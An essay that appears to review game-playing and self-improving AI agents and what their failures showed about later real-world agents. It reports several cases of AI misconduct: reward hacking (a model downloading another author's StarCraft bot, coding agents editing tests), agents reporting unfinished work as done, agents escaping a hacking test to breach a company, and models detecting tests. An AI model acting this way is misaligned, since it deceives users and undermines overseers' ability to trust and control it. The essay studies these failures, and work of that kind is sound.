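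A model trained on self-written puzzles still needed people to watch it. In one reasoning trace, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and urged more work on safety.

### SIMA 2 practises in games and generated worlds

Python can check a puzzle exactly, but most commercial games have no such check, so *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) used Gemini as the judge. The SIMA 2 agent is a small Gemini model that plays 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It was trained mainly on recordings of people playing. Without that training, the same small model completed 3.2% of the test tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Their knowledge of games was evidently not enough for them to control a character. Voyager had avoided this problem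 by using ready-made control functions.

To improve SIMA 2, one Gemini model proposes tasks that look possible from the agent's current position. SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

The researchers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To test the scoring and training without the task-setter, they began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

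Gemini then set the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that help a player progress. It gave SIMA 2 extra practice in weak areas, including ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. Afterwards, people gave SIMA 2 instructions for climbing the game's tech tree. It got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour.

The other experiment used Genie 3, which generates realistic worlds that an agent can move around in. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and improved on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom, where it had not practised. This transfer is better evidence of general learning than OMNI-EPIC's separate networks could provide.

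But in both Genie 3 and the fixed-list test, the same Gemini judge supplied the training scores and measured the improvement, so SIMA 2 may have learned partly to do whatever the judge scored highly. The SIMA Team had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. The progress through ASKA's tech tree is less open to this doubt, because a player can see whether a shelter has been built.

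Training the weights also reduced SIMA 2's abilities outside games, a problem Voyager avoided by leaving its model's weights unchanged. After its main training on games, but before the self-improvement experiments, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics benchmark and 19.5% lower on a science one.

### Coding agents that plant their own bugs

Software already comes with tests, so it suits this kind of training better than most work. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, gave a model real software projects and trained it in two roles. In the first, it works out how to run a project's tests, breaks the program so that some of them fail, and weakens the tests to hide the damage. In the second, it sees what the tests required before they were weakened and must repair the program. If a repair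 fails, the resulting program can be used as a new, more complicated repair task.

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks it set itself. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a copy that learned from problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Because both copies used the same projects and training settings, this is probably the clearest evidence that self-set tasks can train a model better than human ones.

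A model that trained only on bugs saved from an earlier run did worse than one that kept inventing new ones. But rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty, using a formula adapted from Absolute Zero, made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single solve rate is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do little harm.

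*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to target the tasks more precisely. After each round, a larger model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts and writes a collection of skills describing repair methods that worked and mistakes that recurred. The agent then uses these skills to write new exercises for itself. The skills therefore help to decide what the agent practises, whereas Voyager retrieved skills to solve a task.

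Socratic-SWE raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4% over three rounds of 12,000 tasks each. Wei and colleagues' method reached 47.0% with the same number of tasks. A version of Absolute Zero adapted to software repair peaked in the second round and then got worse. Socratic-SWE was still improving when the experiment ended, but three rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off.

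It also scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, though with only 14.6%. Agents in that benchmark do varied jobs through a command line, so some of the benefit carried over from fixing bugs to using tools more generally.

Xiao and colleagues rewarded tasks that would push the model's weights in the same direction as a set of trusted tasks, rather than rewarding tasks for their solve rate. The reward is v × cos(g, G), where g is the direction in which training on the task would change the weights, G is the direction for the trusted tasks, and v is 1 for a valid task and 0 for an invalid one. The agent wrote its own exercises, but the trusted tasks, which determined what counted as improvement, came from an existing benchmark.

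### Why self-written tasks become repetitive

When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better results by telling it to delete large pieces of code, and better still by also having it undo past changes from a project's history. Much of the variety in the bugs therefore came from human programmers' earlier work.

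Other researchers ran into the same problem. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, found that a general request for diverse tasks kept producing the same few patterns. It therefore specifies the subject, the number of tools and the number of steps in each request, drawing them from a mixture the user sets. In *GASP* (2026), a coding model given guidance on which tasks to set did better than Absolute Zero, which had no such guidance. Without one of the method's filters, variety collapsed at different times in different runs, and the runs that stayed varied longer scored higher.

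Tasks can also look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this the Diversity Illusion and treats it as a major cause of collapse. To counter it, the method penalises tasks that resemble earlier ones and compares tasks by the skills they require instead of their wording. The comparison relies on code, so it may not work in subjects that are hard to express formally.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the deeper limit by imagining a person who could learn only by typing into Python. That person might master every detail of the language but would never discover what programmers have learned from building large systems. A model that invents puzzles from its own knowledge is in much the same position. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes one response, Anchored Self-Play, which mixes real bugs into training and rewards the model for inventing bugs that resemble them.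 The survey also cites an analysis linking continued improvement to how much new information the training tasks supply, rather than to the number of tasks.

### The need for a reliable checker

Repetition slows learning, but bad tasks can ruin the model. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) trained models to predict what Python programs would print. When the researchers removed the filter that kept out invalid tasks, training collapsed and never recovered, whatever reward they used. The same collapse occurred with a small artificial language that no model could have learned beforehand, so quirks of Python were not the cause. Partial checking could make the problem worse, since training collapsed faster when the task-setter's rewards depended on true answers but the solver's did not.

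This fits the modest effect of difficulty rewards in the coding experiments. Those experiments kept their validity checks throughout, and a badly chosen exercise harms a solver's training much less than an incorrect answer key does.

Even in programming, a check can pass for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* separates three results that are easy to confuse: a program may finish without crashing, match the model's prediction, or pass tests from a trusted source. Only the last depends on something outside the model. Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before grading a repair, in case the model had edited them. They also deleted the project's history so the model could not look up the original code.

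Much human work has no such tests. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a way to measure success, a task-setter cannot tell how difficult its tasks are. The tasks may then swing between trivial and impossible. The task-setter also tends to choose neat, familiar exercises and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. A model could set itself essays to write, but it would need a reliable judge of their quality before it could learn much from them.

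### Who sets the tasks at leading laboratories?

Google DeepMind and Meta have published some details of where their training tasks come from, and people supplied many of the tasks. For SIMA 2's main round of reinforcement learning, Google put paid participants into random positions in its training games and asked them to suggest tasks. It added tasks from recordings of human play by detecting when a player had reached a goal and pairing that moment with an earlier point in the game. Google used tasks generated by Gemini only in the later self-improvement experiments.

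Meta's usual training for coding agents also relied on people for problem descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues compared their own method with this approach. They wrote in 2025 that the tasks used to train other recent open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, depended heavily on human knowledge too.

Neither company's account gives the mix of human and generated tasks used to train a flagship commercial model. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers train on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles, which suggests that generated tasks are common. But people can write the software that generates such puzzles, so their use would not show that models choose what to learn.

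Google also removed any suggested task that a person could not finish within a time limit. This was a sensible way to exclude impossible tasks, but it would also have excluded tasks that only an agent could do.

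## Which failures appeared in game worlds before they appeared in real work?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues listed the mistakes Voyager made. Its critic sometimes misjudged results, its curriculum proposed items that didn't exist in the game, and GPT-4 called functions that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues were confident that better models and better fine-tuning of open models would overcome these limitations.

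The models got much better, but by 2026 agents were also copying other people's answers, and in one case a group of them broke into another company's systems. Some of these failures appeared in games first, while others appeared in real work before they appeared in games.

### Misjudging success

As an example of a bad verdict, Wang and colleagues report that the critic, GPT-4, sometimes failed to accept string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. It did this even though rotten flesh counted as proof of a dead zombie in its prompt. But the inventory alone can't show whether the agent fought a spider, because a player can also get string by breaking cobwebs, and a dead spider may drop none.

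Because of that overcautious error, Voyager wasted coding rounds on a task it had already completed and left a working program out of its library. Coding agents given real jobs made the opposite error, reporting that a feature worked or that the tests passed when they had not finished the feature or run the tests. This usually does more harm, because a user who believes the report stops checking.

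Voyager's critic could make that mistake too, but nobody knows how often it did. Voyager found far fewer items without the critic, so the critic's verdicts were useful, but that result doesn't measure how often they were right.

Both errors arise partly because a model that can't see a result tends to assume the usual one. A coding agent that hasn't run its program is in much the same position as a critic that can't see the spider, and better evidence helps in both cases.

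But a coding agent can usually run its program, so if it reports success without doing so, the cause is probably not a lack of available evidence. Training may be partly to blame, since a model rewarded for answers that look complete will learn to produce them whether or not the work is done. Voyager's setup did little to encourage this, because the critic judged each result from a fresh prompt and GPT-4 didn't have to report to a customer. The spider error was therefore an early sign that models are unreliable judges, but not that agents would overstate their own work.

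Clear examples of overstatement in games came later, such as the Gemini agent that announced it was bringing home blaze powder it had just lost. A related problem appeared in June 2026 in the AI Village, whose agents had four days to beat the hardest games they could without help from code or solver programs. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games. An agent running on DeepSeek instead wrote a large library of gameplay "protocols". Judged by those documents, it would have seemed to be doing well, but an automated system had to remind it six times that it wasn't playing.

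An agent can reach its goal and still leave part of the work unfinished. In Factorio, the player builds an automated factory and usually aims to launch a rocket. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) describes a run in which the model launched one after 13.5 hours of game time, with enemies turned off. It played through a Python library that limited it to a human player's reach and view of the map. Late in the game, the model failed to connect some of its production systems, so it repeatedly carried supplies between them by hand.

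The rules allow this, and the rocket did launch, so it wasn't cheating. It was also an improvement on GPT-5.5, which had failed to use conveyor belts at all. But someone who heard only about the launch would probably assume the factory could launch another rocket without help. Madden knew it couldn't because he had recorded the whole run and its production figures. An employer who asks an agent to automate a monthly report, and sees only the first report, could easily make the same mistake.

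### Finding a shortcut to the score

Of these failures, reward hacking appeared in games the furthest ahead of real work. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, traces OpenAI's cases back almost a decade, to an early model that used glitches to improve its completion times in Sonic the Hedgehog, years before anyone used a language-model agent to write software.

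Pantograph also reports reward hacking in Pan, its Minecraft model that works toward a picture. The training method helps explain this failure. Pan learned from whatever led up to a given video frame, so any route to the picture counts as success. If a user shows Pan a finished wall, Pan could match the picture without building the back of the wall, or by taking stone from a neighbour's house. Voyager's critic had a similar weakness, because it checked the final inventory but not how the agent had filled it.

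A clearer case came from StarSkirmish, a series of contests in which language models each have an hour to write a program, called a bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft. In early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was losing when it downloaded Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Two days later, Astra had 1,000 losses and no wins.

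The choice of Stardust was a good one. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, describes a benchmark based on the same task, which uses Stardust as its standard for top marks. It estimates a bot's chance of beating each of twelve reference bots as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)),

where R is the bot's rating and Rᵢ is the opponent's. It then averages these chances and rescales the average so that the weakest demonstration bot scores 0 and Stardust scores 100. A model that submitted a copy of Stardust would score about 100 without having written a strategy of its own.

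The agent needed a strong bot and could download one of the best in existence, which is a simpler explanation for the download than the frustration cited in the headline. McPheeters let the models on the benchmark read three demonstration bots and play practice games against stronger ones. In his description of the task, McPheeters writes that each model writes a bot, but he doesn't mention a ban on downloading one. Most people would still understand that submitting somebody else's program defeats the purpose, and we would expect a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra to understand this too.

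Coding agents take the same kind of shortcut. By 2025, developers had seen agents make a failing test pass by editing the test or by writing the expected answer into the program. Wei and colleagues restored the original tests before grading their bug-fixing model's repairs because of that risk. In 2026, one of the model-written skills that Li and colleagues tested was close to an answer key.

Reward hacking has the same cause in StarCraft and in software. The score records the result but not who produced it or how, and the agent can reach a shortcut, so games are a good place to study the problem. But the StarCraft case came well after the coding cases and confirmed what was already known. The early warning came from older agents such as the Sonic player, which learned by trial and error without a language model.

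### GPT and Claude teams against each other

Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which ran the Civ50 colony, also set teams of ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams of ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest. Each team tries to destroy the other's bed, which stops the other team's players from coming back to life. The GPT team attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended, according to 凤凰网.

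During the contest, a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and told their teammates about another way to break them. Some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up.

The second game, Mindustry, combines factory building with real-time battles. Each side had 50 agents, and the GPT team won six of seven matches. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers credited the team's swarm-like organisation, in which agents divided tasks finely and messaged each other constantly. The Claude agents worked more as if they had one leader, and made decisions by consensus. Seven matches are too few to rule out luck, since one of two equally good teams would win at least six about one time in eight.

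The GPT agents may also have looked for an unfair advantage. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNET article, describes them as prone to "cheating" by seeking out source code, and adds that the Claude agents did not exploit the game's mechanics. I would not put much weight on this second-hand report, and 凤凰网 describes the same matches without mentioning source code. Mindustry's code is public, so reading it to learn the rules would be more like studying a manual than stealing an opponent's plans. Neither account suggests that source code won any of the matches.

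The agents' responses to the broken tool may be the more useful observation. Employers want an agent to work around an accidental fault, but working around a deliberate restriction is very similar, and the agent may not know which it has met. Training a model to keep trying after a failure could make both behaviors more common. The Claude agents that gave up were less useful in that match, but an agent that accepts an obstacle is easier to restrict.

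The contrast could be due to different models, different prompts or luck. The researchers have released the agents and game environments, so others can repeat the matches and check whether it holds.

### Leaving the test

The most serious failure of 2026 happened outside games. OpenAI's agents cheated on a test of hacking ability, which led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By late August, OpenAI had slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

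GPT-6 Astra's download of Stardust was not a preview of the breach, since it happened more than a month after Axios reported on the breach. It does resemble the breach on a smaller scale. In both cases, agents that were supposed to do well on a test went outside it for help, but the StarCraft incident spoiled only a tournament entry, which McPheeters could fix by restoring some code.

Voyager could hardly have provided a preview either. It had to follow rules, such as not searching for blocks more than 32 blocks away, but little outside the game would have helped it find more items. Each GPT-4 call also produced only one answer, and the scaffold determined what came next. Agents that work for hours with a command line and an internet connection have many more chances to leave their task.

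Later game experiments mostly enforced their limits in software. Faldor and colleagues ran their four Gemini agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, and could watch the run on a live dashboard. These precautions were sensible, and the agents' good behaviour is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether they would respect a limit they could cross.

Developers now test for this directly by giving a model a task with a forbidden shortcut available. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Models differ widely in how often they take the shortcut. Because the tests are designed to elicit this behavior, the rates are not estimates of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

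### What the games could not show

Some of the problems that now worry safety researchers most were absent from the early game experiments. Since 2025, for example, evaluators have found that models sometimes note in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a good test result may not predict how it will behave in real work.

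Minecraft was poorly suited to revealing whether an agent would detect a test and behave differently during it. Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 that it was playing Minecraft, so there was nothing to detect. The agent also had little reason to behave differently when watched, because it had no user to mislead, no secrets to protect, and no way to hurt anyone outside the game. Wang and colleagues rightly called Minecraft "a safe and harmless 3D video game environment". Because it was harmless, it was a good place to run unfamiliar code, but researchers could learn little there about how an agent behaves when something valuable is at stake.

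Civ50's agents protected their lives even though dying had almost no consequences for them, perhaps because people in the texts they had learned from treat death as serious. So low stakes don't always make agents careless. To find out whether an agent is bolder or more cautious in a game than at work, we have to compare the same agent in both settings.

Researchers can also design games that reward lying or stealing. Akkil and colleagues did this in their simulated towns, where some agents begged for credits they already had. Games are especially useful for this work because they keep a complete record of what happened. In an office, an investigator may never find out whether an agent's claim was false, or whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake. The early Minecraft projects also had complete records but mostly used them to count items.

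### When researchers connected the two

The Voyager paper's only safety warning concerned physical robots, which could injure someone. Software agents reached ordinary workplaces before robots did, and the weakness that mattered there was a model's unreliable judgement of whether a task was done, which the paper had listed as a technical limitation.

The Voyager paper predicted in 2023 that stronger models would fix its agent's errors. That was reasonable for errors that come from ignorance, such as the copper sword or the missed spider, and almost all of Voyager's failures were of this kind. But stronger models are also better at finding shortcuts. GPT-4 often struggled to get its own functions to run, while GPT-6 Astra could find a champion StarCraft bot, download it and enter it in a contest. Errors from ignorance tend to fade as models improve, but shortcuts may become more common unless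 training or supervision prevents them.

Safety researchers were already paying attention to games, and reward hacking in games was a standard example in their field before Voyager existed. But the builders of Voyager, the best-known Minecraft agent, presented it as a step toward more capable agents and treated its errors as obstacles to that goal.

By October 2026, the emphasis had changed. Y Combinator introduced its Minecraft and Mindustry experiments by calling the behaviour of groups of agents "one of the most pressing challenges in AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It cited the Hugging Face breach, which had already happened, as evidence of the danger.

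## What did people expect these agents to lead to, and were they right?

Voyager's developers, Wang and colleagues, expected agents to keep learning while the language model inside them stayed the same. In 2023 they called Voyager a starting point for generalist agents "without tuning the model parameters". They wrote that earlier language-model agents couldn't build up knowledge over long periods. They argued that to do so, an agent had to propose tasks suited to its abilities, refine and store its skills, and keep looking for new things to do. They also said other agents could use the skill library as a plug-and-play asset.

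Some journalists also saw the scaffold as the important part. John Koetsier wrote in Forbes that developers could get stunning results by pairing GPT-4 with software that "stores sequences that work and remembers what does not". The claim about remembering failures was too generous, since Voyager recorded which tasks it had failed but not why.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that AI systems would soon have to learn from their own attempts as well as from passively collected data.

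Altera made the boldest claims. In September 2024 its founder, Robert Yang, called Project Sid "the first-ever agent civilization" and said the company was solving agents' deepest problems, including coherence and long-term progress, according to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*. Altera expected a self-improving society to develop and compared this to how language models become coherent once they are large enough.

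Slashdot's readers were mostly unimpressed. One pointed out that Minecraft has no rules for religion and doesn't reward players for joining one, so a religion spreading among agents might mean very little. Another complained that researchers usually give agents an unfair advantage in such games, such as perfect information. A third expected no practical outcome. These comments hold up well. Altera counted converts by searching for words like "spaghetti", Voyager received a list of the blocks around it, and Yang later said that Project Sid had not led to a product people wanted.

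Nobody quoted here gave a number or a date, so we can only compare their expectations with what happened.

| What the game agents suggested | Agents outside games in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents will act by writing code | Yes, this is routine |
| They will correct errors from feedback | Yes, most reliably when a program can check the result |
| They will store skills | Yes, but people write most of the useful ones |
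| They will choose their own tasks | They choose the steps, while people usually choose the goal |
| They will improve without changes to their weights | Partly, though new models brought much of the improvement |
| They will work in large teams | Yes, on some jobs that divide into separate parts |

The first two rows are the clearest successes. Coding agents now routinely use Voyager's loop of writing code, running it and reading the errors, and the Gemini team that killed the Ender Dragon consisted of ordinary coding agents.

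### How long a job can an agent finish?

Most of Voyager's tasks would take a practised player a few minutes at most. The best-known measure of how long a task current agents can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

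METR finds this point by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A user who wants more reliability has to accept much shorter tasks. If β is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

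In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours, measured on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour.

The trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

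Agents do much worse on the jobs researchers give them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the 23% in March, but much lower than METR's horizon would suggest for tasks of that length.

Results also varied greatly with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent therefore needs to consider the kind of work as well as its length.

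Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts based on METR's measure badly overstate what agents can do. An extrapolation from a general index of AI capability puts the longest task that the best models in September could complete with 80% success at 26.7 hours. By his calculation, that is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes).

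Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because METR's own figure of 27 hours is for success half the time, a much easier standard. Real tasks may also include some that nobody could complete as described. If a quarter of requests rest on a bad idea or a missing file, an agent can never reach 80% success, however short the tasks are. Naam lists this objection among the replies to his argument. A large gap still remains, and it has the same cause as many of the problems with game results. Benchmark designers choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, which employees' requests often lack.

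### Did the improvement come from training or from scaffolds?

Wang and colleagues' phrase about not tuning the model's parameters was right if it meant that people can build a useful agent by calling somebody else's model, as many businesses now do. It was mostly wrong if it meant that agents would become more capable over the years without further training. GPT-4's successors did far better than GPT-4 because their developers trained new models.

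Ideally, we would separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by running an old model in a new scaffold and a new model in an old one. Nobody has done this for Voyager. The closest comparison comes from the ARC games, where preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning tripled its score, while replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the standard scaffold raised the score eightfold. Both effects were large there, but the new model made more difference than the new scaffold. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured the tripling separately and scores can't exceed 100%.

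The Pokémon results showed that a scaffold can't make up for a model too weak to use it, and that stronger models need fewer aids but gain more from simple ones, such as a notes file.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had trained models specifically for these subjects, where a program can check each answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no clear speed-up on another test, in which models had no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Training explains this pattern better than scaffolds do, because a better notes file or search tool should also help in subjects without checkable answers.

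It also supports Hughes and colleagues' prediction that models would need to learn from their own attempts. The models became better at solving problems, but where companies have described their methods, people still supplied many of the tasks that the models practised on.

Training against a checker also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression of a new model, but we would expect this kind of fault in a model that had learned mainly from scores.

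Agents do improve without any training on a smaller scale. In SkillsBench, agents succeeded more often with skills written by people, but not with skills that the models wrote for themselves in advance. Voyager's developers were right that knowledge could be stored outside the model, but they expected the agent to write it.

### Can agents tell what is worth doing?

In Minecraft, Voyager could choose a reasonable next task because GPT-4's training data covered the game and almost any new item counted as progress. Choosing a research project is harder because there are far more options, most aren't worth doing, and it may take months to find out which ones are.

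*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which people had a strong preference. They estimate that another human researcher would share that preference in 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 did so in 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

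In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test again on newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models may not be worse. But the results show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models have shown in coding.

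The test is limited because it measures agreement with people, who can be wrong about which research will turn out well. All the proposals also came from one model, so they may have differed less than proposals from a real laboratory would.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoided the first problem by giving six models the literature in four fields up to 2025 and comparing their proposals, more than 90,000 in all, with papers researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the widest gap in likelihood of success.

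Comparing a model's proposals with published papers would miss any that were better than what people did. The experts' ratings suggest there were few of these, because the proposals that resembled no human paper tended to be rated lowest. That is discouraging for open-ended learning, because the models could easily produce new ideas, but open-ended learning depends on finding ones that are also useful.

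Agents do much better once somebody has set the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), where the research problem was fixed, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the human experts did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten faults that existing tests could measure, such as deception and flattery, and let agents do the whole job of looking for fixes. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and looked at its scores before trying again.

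The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't help. The contest suited the agents because they could make repeated attempts against the same tests. But their best methods also worked on a test they had not used and on larger models.

*rTaste* (2026) shows how an agent can be good at coming up with ideas but poor at choosing between them. Each agent read a new paper, proposed five small experiments, predicted their results and ranked them. About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models were good. But the paper found no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked highest was better than the one it wrote first.

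*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR found a similar difference when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

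Models have also improved at open-ended work, even as the gap has grown. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The other kind of ability is improving much faster, or at least its improvement is much easier to see.

Voyager's curriculum gave little sign of this, because Minecraft's recipes largely determined which task was a better next step. The agent proposed its own tasks, but doing so took less judgement than it appeared to.

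### Do large teams of agents work?

Altera expected a society of agents to become more capable as it grew and as relations between the agents improved. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, nearly as many as in Altera's largest simulation, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

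CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown and that credit was in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

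Outsiders can't easily tell how much the agents found for themselves. Voyager's results raised the same problem on a much smaller scale. Whatever the answer, searching a database is very different from running a village, because the search divides easily into parts and the agents don't compete for resources such as food.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why large teams of agents might still become useful for a wide range of work. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as fixing one bug, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split up, and almost any project that takes years consists of shorter pieces. If so, agents that reliably complete jobs of about 80 hours could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

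Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that no list of tasks can capture. Splitting a six-month project into tasks cleanly enough for a team without that understanding might take two months.

Altera had noticed a related problem in 2024. Its agents advanced through Minecraft's tools fastest when they communicated little and concentrated on their own goals, but such agents were bad at tasks that required cooperation. This observation has held up better than the company's predictions. Two years later, Civ50's talkative agents went hungry, while the much quieter Gemini team killed the dragon.

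### Which forecasts can be scored?

The numerical forecasts came from people who measured models on work tasks rather than in games. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. In an informal poll, METR's staff gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

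In early March, Cotra decided that the earlier guess of 24 hours for the end of the year was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

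METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, so the January forecast was very close and the March one looks about four times too high. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, while Cotra's guess was about tasks like the old ones. She had also warned that METR might be unable to measure such long horizons by the end of the year. The January forecast therefore looks better than the March correction, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

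Cotra had based the January forecast mostly on extrapolation. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Continuing that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case progress was speeding up. Extrapolating from routine measurements gave a better idea of 2026 than anything people wrote about Minecraft in 2023.

### Would Voyager have looked important without hindsight?

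We remember Voyager partly because coding agents later succeeded. People built many other language-model agents in 2023, and if a different approach had succeeded, a history of agents might begin with one of those. Picking out early demonstrations because of what succeeded later makes them seem more informative than they were.

Suppose an agent demonstrates a striking ability in a game, and we want to forecast whether that ability will reach ordinary work within three years. How much the demonstration should change the forecast depends on how often abilities that spread this way had such a demonstration, divided by how often abilities that did not spread had one. Voyager can provide evidence only about the first rate.

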